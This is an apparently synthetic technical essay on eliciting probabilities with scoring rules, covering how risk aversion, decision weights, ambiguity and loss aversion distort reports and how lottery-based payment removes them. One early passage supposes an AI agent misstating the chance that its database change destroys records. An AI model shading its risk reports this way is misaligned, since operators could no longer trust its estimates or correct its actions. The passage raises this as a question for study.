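# Eliciting probabilities from experts and AI systems whose reports may be distorted by decision weights

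## Beliefs, scoring rules and decision weights

Probability elicitation means getting an expert, a survey respondent or a computer system to state numerically how likely an event is. Its main tool is the scoring rule, which sets a payment for each probability the forecaster might state and each possible outcome. Under the standard scoring rules, a forecaster who cares only about her expected payment does best by reporting the probability she believes. Most people don't choose between gambles by expected payment alone, so the probabilities they report under these rules can differ from the ones they believe.

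A weather forecaster believes there is a 75% chance of rain tomorrow. Her employer pays her by the quadratic rule, the best-known scoring rule. If she states a probability r, she receives, in hundreds of dollars, 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − r² if it stays dry. Stating 75% would earn her 0.94 in rain and 0.44 in dry weather. She states 61% instead, which earns 0.85 or 0.63. This lowers her expected payment by only 0.02 and raises the worse payment by more than two fifths. Wakker, Offerman and colleagues predicted the 61% report in a 2009 lecture, *Extracting Knowledge Using Decision Principles*, for someone who dislikes risk and weighs probabilities in the way that experiments commonly find.

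Anyone who has to act on the forecast wants the forecaster's actual belief, 75%. If covering a building site costs a contractor 70 and rain on an uncovered site costs him 100, he should cover it whenever the chance of rain exceeds 70%. If he hears 61%, he leaves the site uncovered, which saves 70 but has an expected cost of 75. The atmospheric scientist Daniel Wilks describes the probability format as essential for separating the forecaster's role from that of the people who decide. The forecaster provides the probability, and the contractor weighs it against his own costs. If she adjusts the probability to suit her own finances, her risk aversion affects his decision.

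The same division of labour matters when an AI system acts for someone. Suppose an operator asks an AI agent how likely its planned change to a database is to destroy records, and allows the change if the answer is below 5%. The operator should decide how much risk to accept, but she can do so only if the number reflects the agent's estimate and nothing else. Suppose the agent has the same attitudes and pay schedule as the forecaster. By the same formula, if it believed the chance of harm was 2%, it would report about 14%, and the operator would block a change she meant to allow. If it believed the chance was 75%, it would report 61%. The distortion pulls reports towards one half from both sides, so it can cause false alarms and also make serious risks look smaller. Only experiments can show whether language models distort probabilities in this way.

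### What makes honesty pay

The 75% is the forecaster's belief p, the probability she actually holds for the event. The 61% is her reported probability r. *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) gives two reasons why simply asking her for p may fail. Many people cannot or will not think in probabilities about a one-off event such as rain on a particular day, and those who can may have no clear incentive to answer truthfully.

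Economists therefore tend to define belief through choice. In Healy's *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture notes updated in March 2026, believing that an event has probability p means finding two offers equally good: a prize if the event occurs, or the same prize with an objective chance of p. That chance is the event's matching probability. The definition requires p to stay the same whatever the size of the prize. It doesn't rely on introspection, so it can apply to a person who has never thought about percentages, and in principle to a machine.

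A scoring rule is proper if an agent who maximises her expected score does best by reporting her belief. For the quadratic rule the proof takes three lines:

- The expected payment is p(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)(1 − r²).
- Its slope in r is 2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r, which simplifies to 2(p − r).
- The slope is positive below r = p and negative above it, so the payment peaks at r = p.

The same algebra shows that an agent who believes p but states r loses (r − p)² on average. The forecaster loses about 2 per cent of the maximum payment if her report is 14 percentage points from her belief, and would lose 0.25 per cent if it were five points away. Honesty maximises her expected payment, but a small lie reduces it so little that a modest dislike of risk is enough to make the lie more attractive.

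A scoring rule can pay more for higher confidence in what actually happens and still not be proper. Suppose a forecaster who reports a probability r of rain is paid r if it rains and 1 − r if it doesn't. If the forecaster's belief is 75%, the expected payment is 0.25 + 0.5r, which is highest at r = 1, so the best report is 100%. Under this linear rule, everyone with a belief above one half reports 100% and everyone with a belief below it reports 0%, so the employer learns only whether a belief is above or below one half.

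The other widely used rule is logarithmic. It pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not, so all its payments are zero or negative. Its expected value, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), also peaks at r = p. The course chapter *Scoring Rules* gives the example of someone who bets on rain at 20%, snow at 30% and neither at 50%. If it snows, she scores ln 0.3, about −1.2, while a rival who gave snow 10% would score −2.3. Machine learning uses the same quantity with the sign reversed and calls it log loss. The logarithmic rule differs most from the quadratic one at extreme probabilities. Someone who states 0% for an event that then occurs loses 1 relative to the maximum under the quadratic rule, but an infinite amount under the logarithmic rule, which makes the latter awkward to pay out in cash.

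The idea came from a dispute over how to grade weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a forecaster may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather, and so end up "hedging" against the scoring system. He wanted a score that didn't encourage this. His score is a penalty that adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome over all the categories (such as rain and no rain). It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The payment to the forecaster above is 1 minus half of Brier's penalty.

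Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist who did most to develop subjective probability, published the same idea in 1962. Kothiyal and colleagues believe he reached it independently, partly because he could not read English at the time, and they note that the American statistician Leonard Savage confirmed this in 1971.

Savage's 1971 paper supplied the general theory, which Healy presents as a menu of bets. Each possible report is a bet with one payment for rain and another for dry weather. A bet's expected payment, plotted against the agent's probability of rain p, is a straight line from its dry payment at p = 0 to its rain payment at p = 1. An agent who maximises expected payment chooses the bet whose line is highest at her own p. The rule is proper when the line for each report r is the highest at p = r. This holds when each line is the tangent at p = r to a single convex, bowl-shaped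 curve. For the quadratic rule, the curve is 1 − p + p². Any other convex curve yields another proper rule, so there are infinitely many.

### From expected value to decision weights

All of this assumes that the agent maximises expected payment. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payments, each multiplied by its probability, and an agent who ranks gambles by that sum is risk-neutral. Such an agent would pay up to 50 for a 50% chance of receiving 100.

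Few people would pay that much, and the classic explanation is that a second 50 adds less to their satisfaction than the first. Expected utility theory therefore replaces each payment x with a utility U(x) and keeps the probabilities as multipliers. With U(x) = √x, an even chance of 100 has an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 for certain. A utility function that flattens like this makes an agent risk-averse. It also invalidates the three-line proof, because the forecaster now maximises expected utility. Healy explains that Savage's simplest remedy was to keep the payments small, since a utility curve is nearly straight over small sums.

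Small payments do nothing about a different departure from expected value, which concerns the probabilities. In many experiments people choose as if a 1% chance counted for more than 1%, and as if a 99% chance fell well short of certainty. A weighting function w describes this by turning each probability into the weight it receives in a choice, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a convenient form, and Wakker and colleagues use it with an exponent of 0.65:

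w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65)

| Probability p | Weight w(p) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 1/3 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2/3 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 |

The formula gives 0.57 for w(2/3), although the lecture slides print 0.51. The curve is an inverted S, steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in between. It crosses the diagonal at about 0.37, so it inflates probabilities below that point and shrinks those above it. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.75 adds only 0.19 to its weight, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.05.

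It would be natural to multiply each utility by the weight of its own probability and stop there. That leads to nonsense. The weights for 0.75 and 0.25 are 0.64 and 0.29, which sum to 0.93, so an agent with linear utility would value a payment of 20 in rain and 20 in dry weather at 18.6, although she is certain to get 20. She would even prefer 19 in cash. Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982 for known probabilities, removes the problem by making an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. With two outcomes, the better one gets w of its probability and the worse one gets whatever is left:

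value = w(p)·U(better) + (1 − w(p))·U(worse), where p is the probability of the better outcome

The multipliers w(p) and 1 − w(p) are the decision weights. They always sum to 1, so a certain 20 is worth 20 again.

Two bets on tomorrow's weather show how an outcome's rank affects its decision weight. Suppose utility is linear and the chance of rain is 75%. The first bet pays 100 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. Rain is the better outcome, so it gets a weight of w(0.75) = 0.64 and dry weather gets the remaining 0.36. The bet is worth about 71 to the agent, compared with an expected value of 80. The second bet swaps the payments. Dry weather is now the better outcome, so it gets a weight of w(0.25) = 0.29 and rain gets the remaining 0.71. This bet is worth about 43, compared with an expected value of 40. The agent's belief in rain is the same in both bets, but the decision weight of rain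 rises from 0.64 to 0.71 when rain becomes the worse outcome. The two values of w sum to 0.93, and the remaining 0.07 goes to whichever event pays less. This is why Kothiyal and colleagues speak of pessimism when the weights of an event and its complement sum to less than 1.

A scoring rule gives the forecaster this kind of bet and lets her choose which one. Under the quadratic rule, a report above 50% pays more if it rains, a report below 50% pays more if it doesn't, and a report of 50% pays 0.75 either way. Her report r therefore determines both the payments and the weight her belief receives. This depends little on which theory of choice one prefers. Kothiyal and colleagues show that, for gambles with two non-negative outcomes, most current alternatives to expected utility reduce to the rank-dependent formula. These include prospect theory, the model of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman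 and Amos Tversky.

The weighting function takes a probability as its input. The odds are given for the roll of a die, but not for whether a client will repay a loan. Economists call the second kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and examples by Daniel Ellsberg show why it needs separate treatment. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No belief about the second urn can explain this, because red and black would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one. The choices violate Savage's axioms. Savage defended them as a standard of rational choice, but Zappia finds from Savage's private exchanges with Ellsberg and others that he was willing to consider carefully a more realistic system if his critics could produce one. The rank-dependent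 model accounts for the urn choices by giving each event E a weight W(E) that need not come from any probability.

Ambiguity also complicates defining belief by choice. Someone who dislikes unknown odds will accept a lower objective chance in exchange for a bet on the event, so her matching probability falls below her belief. In the lecture's example, an event with a subjective probability of 0.75 has a matching probability of 0.62. Kothiyal and colleagues write that decision theorists have reached no consensus on whether the 0.13 difference reflects her belief or her attitude to ambiguity.

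### Sincerity, belief and accuracy

When an agent states a probability of 61%, we can doubt whether the report is sincere, meaning that the agent intends it as an honest statement of what it thinks; whether it equals the agent's belief; and whether it is accurate, meaning that it fits what happens in the world. A method that settles one of these doubts may not settle the others.

Whether a report is sincere and whether it matches the forecaster's belief are separate questions. A forecaster who cares only about maximising her average payment will state exactly her belief under the quadratic rule, but under the linear rule she will state 100% for the outcome she thinks more likely. Proper rules such as the quadratic are attractive because they elicit beliefs without relying on the forecaster's honesty. However, a candid person may say "fifty-fifty" when she means that she has no idea. A language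 model's verbalised confidence, the probability it states in its output text, might likewise differ from the probability that its choices imply, without any strategy behind the gap.

Accuracy depends on how reported probabilities compare with outcomes. Its most familiar component is calibration, which *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (Seidenfeld, 1985) defines as the match between announced probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, 70% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70% occur. But a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Brier's paper includes ten real forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated over that period, with a penalty of 0.42. The actual forecasts, which tried to tell wet days from dry ones, had a lower penalty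 of 0.19.

Meteorologists have kept a similar distinction for decades. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, uses "consistency" for the match between a forecast and the forecaster's judgment, "quality" for the match between forecast and observation, and "value" for the benefit to people who act on the forecast. Consistency concerns belief, and it is the hardest of the three to check from outside. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, remark that it is entirely under the forecaster's control and difficult for anyone else to verify. They analysed the quality of 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City in detail, but could not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgments.

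Correcting a report to recover the forecaster's belief can make the forecast worse. Suppose she reports 61% when she believes the chance of rain is 75%, and it rains on 61% of those days. Her belief is overconfident, but the payment scheme leads her to understate it, and the two errors cancel, so her reports are calibrated. A contractor who only wants to know about rain is better off using them uncorrected. Recovering the belief is useful to someone studying her judgment, or to an investigator who wants to know how much harm an AI agent expected when it went ahead.

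## How risk attitude and decision weights change the reported probability

To recover the forecaster's belief of 75% from her report of 61%, an investigator has to know how her belief led to that report. Winkler and Murphy showed in 1970 how curved utility changes reports under the quadratic rule. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, warned that probability weighting might also distort reports. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, extended the analysis to weighted probabilities and ambiguity.

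### From belief to report and back

The forecaster thinks rain more likely than not, so she looks for her best report among those of 50% or more. In that range rain is the better-paid outcome, so the rank-dependent value of a report r is

w(p)·U(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − w(p))·U(1 − r²)

If she raises r slightly, her payment in rain grows at the rate 2(1 − r) and her payment in dry weather shrinks at the rate 2r. How much each change matters to her depends on the weight of the outcome and on its marginal utility U′, the extra utility that a little more money brings at that level of payment. At her best report above 50%, the gain and the loss balance:

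w(p)·(1 − r)·U′(rain payment) = (1 − w(p))·r·U′(dry payment)

This is the first-order condition. It is easier to read as a statement about odds:

r/(1 − r) = [w(p)/(1 − w(p))] × [U′(rain payment)/U′(dry payment)]

With linear utility and unweighted probabilities, the equation reduces to r = p. A concave utility function, one that flattens as payments grow, makes the second bracket smaller than 1 because the rain payment is larger. If w(p) is below p, the first bracket is smaller than the odds she believes. Either change lowers the report towards 50%, and their effects on the odds multiply.

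The payments depend on r, so r appears on both sides and one usually has to solve for it numerically. Going backwards is easier, because the investigator already has r and can calculate both payments from it:

w(p) = r / [r + (1 − r) × U′(rain payment)/U′(dry payment)]

Applying the inverse of w to the result gives p. For the report of 61%, the payments are 0.85 and 0.63. With square-root utility, the ratio of marginal utilities is √(0.63/0.85), about 0.86, so w(p) is 0.645. The Prelec function equals 0.645 at a probability of about 0.75, which is her belief.

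The investigator needs both U and w to recover the belief from the report, and small errors in the report produce larger errors in the recovered belief. Under the same assumptions, a report of 60% corresponds to a belief of 74.0% and a report of 61% to a belief of 75.5%.

### One belief, four reports

Wakker and colleagues follow a belief of 0.75 through four models of choice, adding one departure from expected value at a time.

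- Under expected value, the best report is 0.75.
- Under expected utility with U(x) = √x, it is 0.69.
- With the same utility function and Prelec weights, it is 0.61.
- If the odds are also unknown, it is 0.52.

In the last step, nobody gives the forecaster odds for tomorrow's rain, so Wakker and colleagues replace w(0.75) in the formula with w(0.62), the weight of her matching probability. They get a report of 0.52 "under plausible assumptions". Using 0.62 with the same utility and weighting functions gives about 0.53, so they must have used slightly different inputs. Either way, she thinks rain is three times as likely as dry weather but reports a probability close to 0.5, as someone with no idea whether it will rain might.

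The order in which the lecture adds the departures hides how much each one does. Solving the first-order condition separately for curved utility and for weights gives these reports when the odds are known:

| Belief | Square-root utility only | Prelec weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
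| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

At a belief of 0.75, the decision weights alone lower the report by 11 percentage points, about twice as much as square-root utility does. This matters for the choice of remedy because square-root utility is the more doubtful of the two assumptions. Kothiyal and colleagues consider linear utility plausible for the moderate sums that experimenters usually pay. With linear utility, the first-order condition reduces to r = w(p), and the forecaster would report 64%.

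Close to certainty, an error that is modest in percentage points is large in relative terms. If both risk attitude and decision weights distort the report, an expert who believes a component has a 1% chance of failing would report about 10%.

### What risk aversion can do by itself

Risk aversion also pulls reports towards 50% under utility functions other than the square root. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove this for all risk-averse agents who maximise expected utility. The proof covers every smooth scoring rule that treats the two outcomes alike and makes honesty the single best policy for a risk-neutral agent. Unless the agent's belief is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, her report lies strictly between her belief and 50%. A more risk-averse agent with the same belief reports a number closer to 50%.

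The proof uses the odds form of the first-order condition with w(p) = p. At a report of 50%, the two payments are equal, so their marginal utilities are equal, and any agent who believes rain is more likely than not gains by reporting slightly more than 50%. She therefore reports 50% only if she believes the probability of rain is exactly 50%.

Someone risk-averse enough to prefer a report of 50% to an honest report may prefer a report in between to either. Examples that compare only honesty and 50% can obscure this. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst with the forecaster's belief and pay schedule. If she is risk-averse enough, she prefers the certain 75 from a report of 50% to the gamble of an honest report. Suppose her utility is exponential, U(x) = −e^(−θx), where x is the payment in hundreds and a larger θ means more risk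 aversion. She starts to prefer the certain 75 to honesty when θ reaches about 2.3, but at that level her best report is about 63%, which she prefers to both.

Savage's advice to keep payments small works only for some utility functions, and only against distortions that come from utility. Under exponential utility, smaller payments bring reports closer to beliefs. For the logarithmic rule, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller find that the log odds of the report equal the log odds of the belief divided by 1 + θb, where b is the size of the payments. If θb is 1, a belief of 75% becomes a report of 63%, and the distortion disappears as b approaches zero. Under square-root utility, shrinking all payments by the same factor leaves the ratio of marginal utilities unchanged, so the forecaster reports 69% whether her employer pays in dollars or in hundreds of dollars. Adding a fixed fee equal to the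 maximum score brings her best report closer to her belief, from 69% to 72%. With linear utility and decision weights, neither changing the size of the payments nor adding a fee affects the report.

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that risk aversion compresses the ratios between reported probabilities, so an outcome believed to be twice as likely as another is reported as less than twice as likely. With more than two outcomes, this can move a reported probability past the equal share, not just towards it. In their example, an agent with exponential utility (θ = 1) faces the logarithmic rule and believes that three outcomes have probabilities of 30%, 5% and 65%. She reports about 35% for the first, which is above the equal share of 33%.

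This can reverse a decision. Suppose a project earns the same profit in scenarios A and B and nothing in scenario C. If the agent in the last example considers the three equally likely, she reports one third for each, and the investor infers a 67% chance of profit. If she instead believes the probabilities are 68% for A, 0% for B and 32% for C, she reports about 59% for A. The investor then rates the project lower than in the first case, although the agent thinks profit is slightly more likely. This cannot happen with two outcomes if the agent maximizes expected utility, because she always reports a higher probability for an outcome when she believes it is more likely.

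Shading also makes experiments on forecasting skill harder to interpret. Palfrey and Wang paid people to predict the next moves of players in a game and found that forecasts were better calibrated under proper rules than under the linear rule, which is not proper. This could mean that proper rules elicit good beliefs. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest that the forecasters may instead have become overconfident by overreacting to recent moves, with risk aversion then pulling their reports back towards 50%. They call their concern purely theoretical, and they have no separate measurement of the forecasters' risk attitudes. Still, the linear rule is not a neutral benchmark here, because someone with logarithmic utility does best under it by reporting honestly.

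### The flat region

Decision weights can make 50% the best report for a whole range of beliefs, which concave utility cannot do. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 55% and her utility is linear. The Prelec function gives rain a weight of 0.49 when rain is the better outcome, and dry weather a weight of 0.42 when dry weather is the better outcome. Both weights are below one half. With payments in dollars and a maximum of $100, she can reason as follows.

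1. A report of 50% pays $75 whatever the weather.
2. A report of 51% pays $75.99 in rain and $73.99 in dry weather. Rain is now the better outcome, with a weight of 0.49, so the extra 99 cents are worth 48 cents to her. The loss of $1.01 gets the remaining weight of 0.51 and costs her 52 cents. She is about 3 cents worse off.
3. A report of 49% pays $75.99 in dry weather and $73.99 in rain. Dry weather is now the better outcome, with a weight of 0.42. The gain is worth 42 cents and the loss costs 58, so she is about 17 cents worse off.
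4. Moving further in either direction makes matters worse, because on each side of 50% her value falls at an increasing rate. The best report is 50%.

A respondent reports 50% whenever an event and its complement both get decision weights below one half. The Prelec function with exponent 0.65 reaches one half at a probability of 0.566, so this flat region runs from about 0.43 to 0.57, as Kothiyal and colleagues show. No formula can recover a belief in that range from the report.

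For an expected-utility agent, the weights are p and 1 − p. They sum to one, so one of them is always at least one half, and there is no flat region. The flat region comes from a jump in the decision weights at a report of 50%, where both payments are equal. Moving to 51% makes rain the better outcome, and moving to 49% makes it the worse one. The forecaster weights the outcomes pessimistically after any move away from the certain payment, however small. Because the payments are equal at 50%, the curvature of a concave utility function does not affect the region's width. Kothiyal and colleagues connect the effect to the gap between the prices at which people will buy and sell the same asset.

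### The weight that the payments never reveal

Another defect of the quadratic rule is that an investigator can use it to learn only about the decision weight of the likelier event.

A report of 70% pays 0.91 in rain and 0.51 in dry weather, and a report of 30% reverses these payments. A forecaster who gives rain the greater weight prefers the 0.91 in rain, so she never reports 30%. The same reasoning applies to every pair of reports that add up to 100%. She always chooses the report that puts the better payment on the event with the greater weight, and the weight the other event would have if it had the better payment never affects her choice. Kothiyal and colleagues call this the half-domain problem. Asking for the probability of dry weather instead doesn't help, because she then faces the same choice of payments under different labels.

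Suppose two forecasters have linear utility and both give rain a weight of 0.64. The first gives dry weather a weight of 0.36, so her weights add up to 1 and she may believe that the chance of rain is 64%. The second gives dry weather a weight of 0.20, which suggests a strong dislike of unknown odds. Both report 64%, so their employer cannot tell from the reports that their weights differ.

Offerman and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment by assuming that the beliefs in an event and its complement sum to one after the effect of the weighting function is removed. This assumption is natural for dice but less safe for ambiguous events, because a study of such events may be investigating whether the two beliefs sum to one. Kothiyal and colleagues avoid both the half-domain problem and the flat region with a comonotonic rule, under which the same outcome always pays more.

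### What a report measures under more general preferences

The formulas so far assume rank-dependent utility. *Proper scoring rules with general preferences* (Chambers, Healy and Lambert, 2019) characterises the best report for a much wider class of agents. The working-paper version, *Dual Scoring*, assumes only that the agent prefers more money to less, that her preferences do not jump when payments change slightly, and that she never dislikes mixing two equally good bets. Such an agent has exactly one best report under any continuous, strictly proper rule.

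A proper scoring rule lets the agent trade money in one outcome for money in the other. Near a report of r, one more dollar if it rains costs her r/(1 − r) dollars if it stays dry. She raises her report until this price equals the rate at which she is willing to trade, so her reported odds are her own exchange rate between money in the two outcomes, at the payments she has chosen. That rate equals the odds she believes if she is risk-neutral, but otherwise it also depends on her utility, decision weights and attitude to ambiguity.

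Chambers and colleagues emphasise that the agent need not have a probability in mind. A report of 61% shows what she would trade, and inferring a belief from it requires further assumptions. They show that an investigator can recover her belief from her report if her utility has one of two standard forms, exponential utility or constant relative risk aversion (which includes the square root). In these cases the quadratic rule also minimises departures from honesty.

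Their theorem also covers a case that helps explain the flat region. Suppose the forecaster cannot settle on one probability and considers anything from 40% to 70% possible. She values each bet by its lowest expected payment over this range. *Dual Scoring* predicts that she will report the probability in her range at which an honest risk-neutral agent would earn least, a result Grünwald and Dawid had already derived in 2004. Under the quadratic rule, that is the probability closest to 50%, so she reports 50%. If her range were 60% to 80%, she would report 60%.

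With linear utility, pessimistic decision weights lead to the same choices as a range of probabilities. For example, a forecaster who gives rain a weight of 0.49 and dry weather a weight of 0.42 makes the same choices as one whose range for rain runs from 49% to 58%, where 58% is one minus the weight of dry weather. The flat region contains the beliefs for which this range includes 50%. So a report of 50% may come from someone with a precise belief who weighs it pessimistically, or from someone with only a rough range in mind.

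Choosing a different proper rule doesn't remove the problem. In *Proper Scoring Rules for General Decision Models*, Chambers (2017; journal version 2008) proves that an agent of this kind always reports a probability from her range, and that for each probability in the range, some rule makes her report it. The experimenter's choice of rule therefore helps determine her report. Chambers also proves that no scoring rule is proper for all agents with a certain kind of pessimistic weights that don't add up to one, even if those agents value money linearly.

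### Loss aversion

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, may also lead people to report 50%. The quadratic rule never pays less than zero, but Offerman and Palley (2015) argue in *Lossed in translation* that people compare their payment with what they expected to receive, so a positive payment can still feel like a loss.

In Offerman and Palley's model, the forecaster forms an expectation about the payment from each possible report. A gain relative to that expectation counts at face value, and a shortfall counts λ times as much. A report's worth to her is the expectation at which these gains and losses, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. In one example, λ is 2.4, the forecaster believes the event has a 70% chance, and the quadratic rule is rescaled so that a report of 50% always pays 0. An honest report pays 0.64 if the event happens and −0.96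 if it doesn't. Its average payment is 0.16, but it is worth −0.17 to her. A report of 60% is worth −0.05, so she does best by reporting 50% and getting 0.

Without probability weighting, the flat region in this model runs from 1/(1 + λ) to λ/(1 + λ). For λ = 2.4, that is from 29% to 71%, far wider than the region the Prelec weights produce. In the simplest version of the model, where gains and losses have no further curvature, the reported odds for beliefs above this region are the believed odds divided by λ. With λ = 2.4, a belief of 75% is reported as 56%.

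The simplest version is also mathematically equivalent to rank-dependent utility with linear utility and the weighting function

w(p) = p / (p + λ(1 − p))

An investigator with a single report therefore cannot tell whether loss aversion or probability weighting distorted it. Comparing reports across a range of beliefs helps somewhat. At a belief of 75%, loss aversion with a λ of about 1.7 and the Prelec weights both produce a report of 64%. At a belief of 90%, the loss-averse agent would report 84% and the agent with Prelec weights 79%. The two theories differ most for unlikely good outcomes, which get too much weight from the Prelec function and too little from loss aversion. However, anyone using the quadratic rule cannot observe that part of the curve because of the half-domain problem.

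In an experiment by Offerman and colleagues, 93 students stated probabilities for events with known chances of 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. One of these twenty chances was 50%, so honest students would have reported 50% in 5% of cases. According to Offerman and Palley, students reported 50% in 15.3% of cases. Concave utility cannot explain the excess. Kothiyal and colleagues, however, write that the loss of discrimination around 50% was not prominent in this experiment.

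The excess is about as large as the Prelec function predicts. Its flat region contains three of the twenty chances (45%, 50% and 55%), which would give 15%. Loss aversion with λ = 2.4 would put nine of the twenty in the flat region and predict 45%, but any λ between about 1.2 and 1.5 would also give 15%. So the experiment is evidence against strong loss aversion in the average student, but mild loss aversion and probability weighting fit the result equally well. The comparison is rough because the 15.3% pools students who probably differed a good deal, and some may have rounded to a convenient number or answered at random.

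### Exaggerated reports and the range of possible causes

Reports can also err in the other direction. A convex utility function, which gets steeper as payments grow, makes an agent risk-seeking. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, cites Winkler and Murphy's finding that such an agent reports a very sharp distribution. Kothiyal and colleagues give an extreme case, with U(x) = e^(2.5x) and an event that the agent considers exactly as likely as not. A report of 50% pays a certain 0.75, but the agent prefers the gamble offered by any nearby report. The agent's best reports are 14% and 86%, which are equally good, so an observer could mistake complete uncertainty for confidence in either direction.

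Decision weights can also lead to exaggerated reports if the agent is optimistic, meaning that w(p) exceeds p for likely events. The Prelec function puts w(p) below p for likely events, so it never leads to exaggeration under the quadratic rule. If someone reports 90% for events with a known chance of 80%, neither concave utility, Prelec weights nor loss aversion is a sufficient explanation. When the chance is unknown, an investigator also has to consider that the agent may be faithfully reporting a belief that is itself too close to 50% or too far from it.

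| Symptom in the reports | Compatible causes | Cannot produce it alone under the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards 50% | Concave utility; weights below the probabilities of likely events; dislike of unknown odds; loss aversion; beliefs that are themselves too cautious | Convex utility |
| Pile-up at exactly 50% | Weights below one half for both an event and its complement; a range of probabilities that includes one half; loss aversion; "fifty-fifty" used to mean "no idea"; rounding and other noise | Concave utility with unweighted probabilities |
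| Exaggeration | Convex utility; weights above the probabilities of likely events; overconfident beliefs; noise | Concave utility; Prelec weights; loss aversion |

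## Paying with chances of winning a fixed prize

Under the quadratic rule, each report sets two possible payments, which the forecaster judges by her utility and by decision weights that depend on which payment is larger. An employer can keep both from affecting her comparison between reports by offering a single prize and letting the report change only the chance of winning it. Healy traces this idea through Savage's 1971 paper to his 1954 book. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf suggested in 1979 that experimenters pay people in lottery tickets instead of money to make them behave as if they were risk-neutral.

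### Two procedures

The more popular version is the binarized rule, which Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, set out in general form (the journal version appeared in 2013). With a prize of $100 it works like this:

1. The forecaster reports a probability r of rain.
2. The employer waits for the weather and calculates her squared error, which is (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry.
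3. A computer draws a number K, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
4. She wins the $100 if her squared error is smaller than K. Otherwise she gets nothing.

Suppose she reports 75% and it stays dry. Her squared error is 0.5625, so a draw of 0.70 wins her the prize and a draw of 0.40 doesn't. Before the draw, her chance of winning is 43.75%. If it had rained, her chance would have been 93.75%. These chances equal the quadratic rule's two payments in hundreds of dollars. If she believes that rain has a 75% chance, her overall chance of winning is 81.25%. Reporting 61% would give her an 84.8% chance in rain and a 62.8% chance in dry weather, or 79.3% overall.

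Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, describe a method that works for any proper score with an upper and a lower limit, not only the quadratic one. The experimenter rescales the score to lie between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the agent's chance of receiving the better of two rewards. This excludes the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit. Hossain and Okui show that changing the measure of error changes what the agent reveals. For a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, squared error elicits her mean and absolute error elicits her median.

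The other main procedure, which Edi Karni published in 2009, compares the report with a random number. David Grether had suggested the same mechanism less formally in 1981.

1. The forecaster reports a probability r of rain.
2. A computer draws a number k between 0% and 100%.
3. If k is no higher than r, she holds a bet on rain and wins the $100 if it rains.
4. If k is higher than r, she holds a lottery ticket that wins the $100 with chance k.

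Suppose again that she believes 75% and reports it. If k is 40%, she gets the bet on rain, which she prefers to a 40% ticket. If k is 82%, she gets the 82% ticket, which she prefers to the bet. Reporting 61% would change neither outcome, but it would hurt her if k were 70%, because she would get a 70% ticket instead of a bet she thinks has a 75% chance of winning. k falls between 61% and 75% in 14% of draws, and in those draws she loses seven percentage points on average. Reporting 61% therefore lowers her chance of winning by about one percentage point, compared with two under the binarized rule.

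### Why decision weights drop out

Let P be the forecaster's overall chance of winning. In the rank-dependent model she values her position at

w(P)·U(prize) + (1 − w(P))·U(nothing)

which equals U(nothing) + w(P)·[U(prize) − U(nothing)]. The bracket is positive if she wants the prize at all, and w rises with P. So the value rises with P too, and her best report is whichever one makes P largest. The curvature of U and the shape of w affect how much she values each chance, but they can't change which chance she likes best.

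It remains to check that honesty makes P largest. Under the binarized rule, P has the same formula as the expected payment of the ordinary quadratic rule, which peaks at r = p. Under Karni's procedure the forecaster holds the bet on rain with probability r, and the tickets contribute the average of k above r, so

P = rp + (1 − r²)/2

with a slope of p − r, which again gives a peak at r = p.

With the Prelec weights, the 81.25% chance from an honest report counts as 0.70, and the 79.3% chance from a report of 61% counts as 0.68. The weighting function lowers both but keeps them in the same order. The flat region also disappears, because winning the prize is the better outcome whatever she reports.

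The argument holds under much weaker assumptions than rank-dependent utility. Hossain and Okui extend it to any agent who prefers a higher chance of the better reward to a lower one. Sandroni and Shmaya point out that the agent must also have a probability for the event and treat it like any other chance. This second assumption is doubtful when the odds are unknown, and an honest answer may then be a matching probability that differs from her belief.

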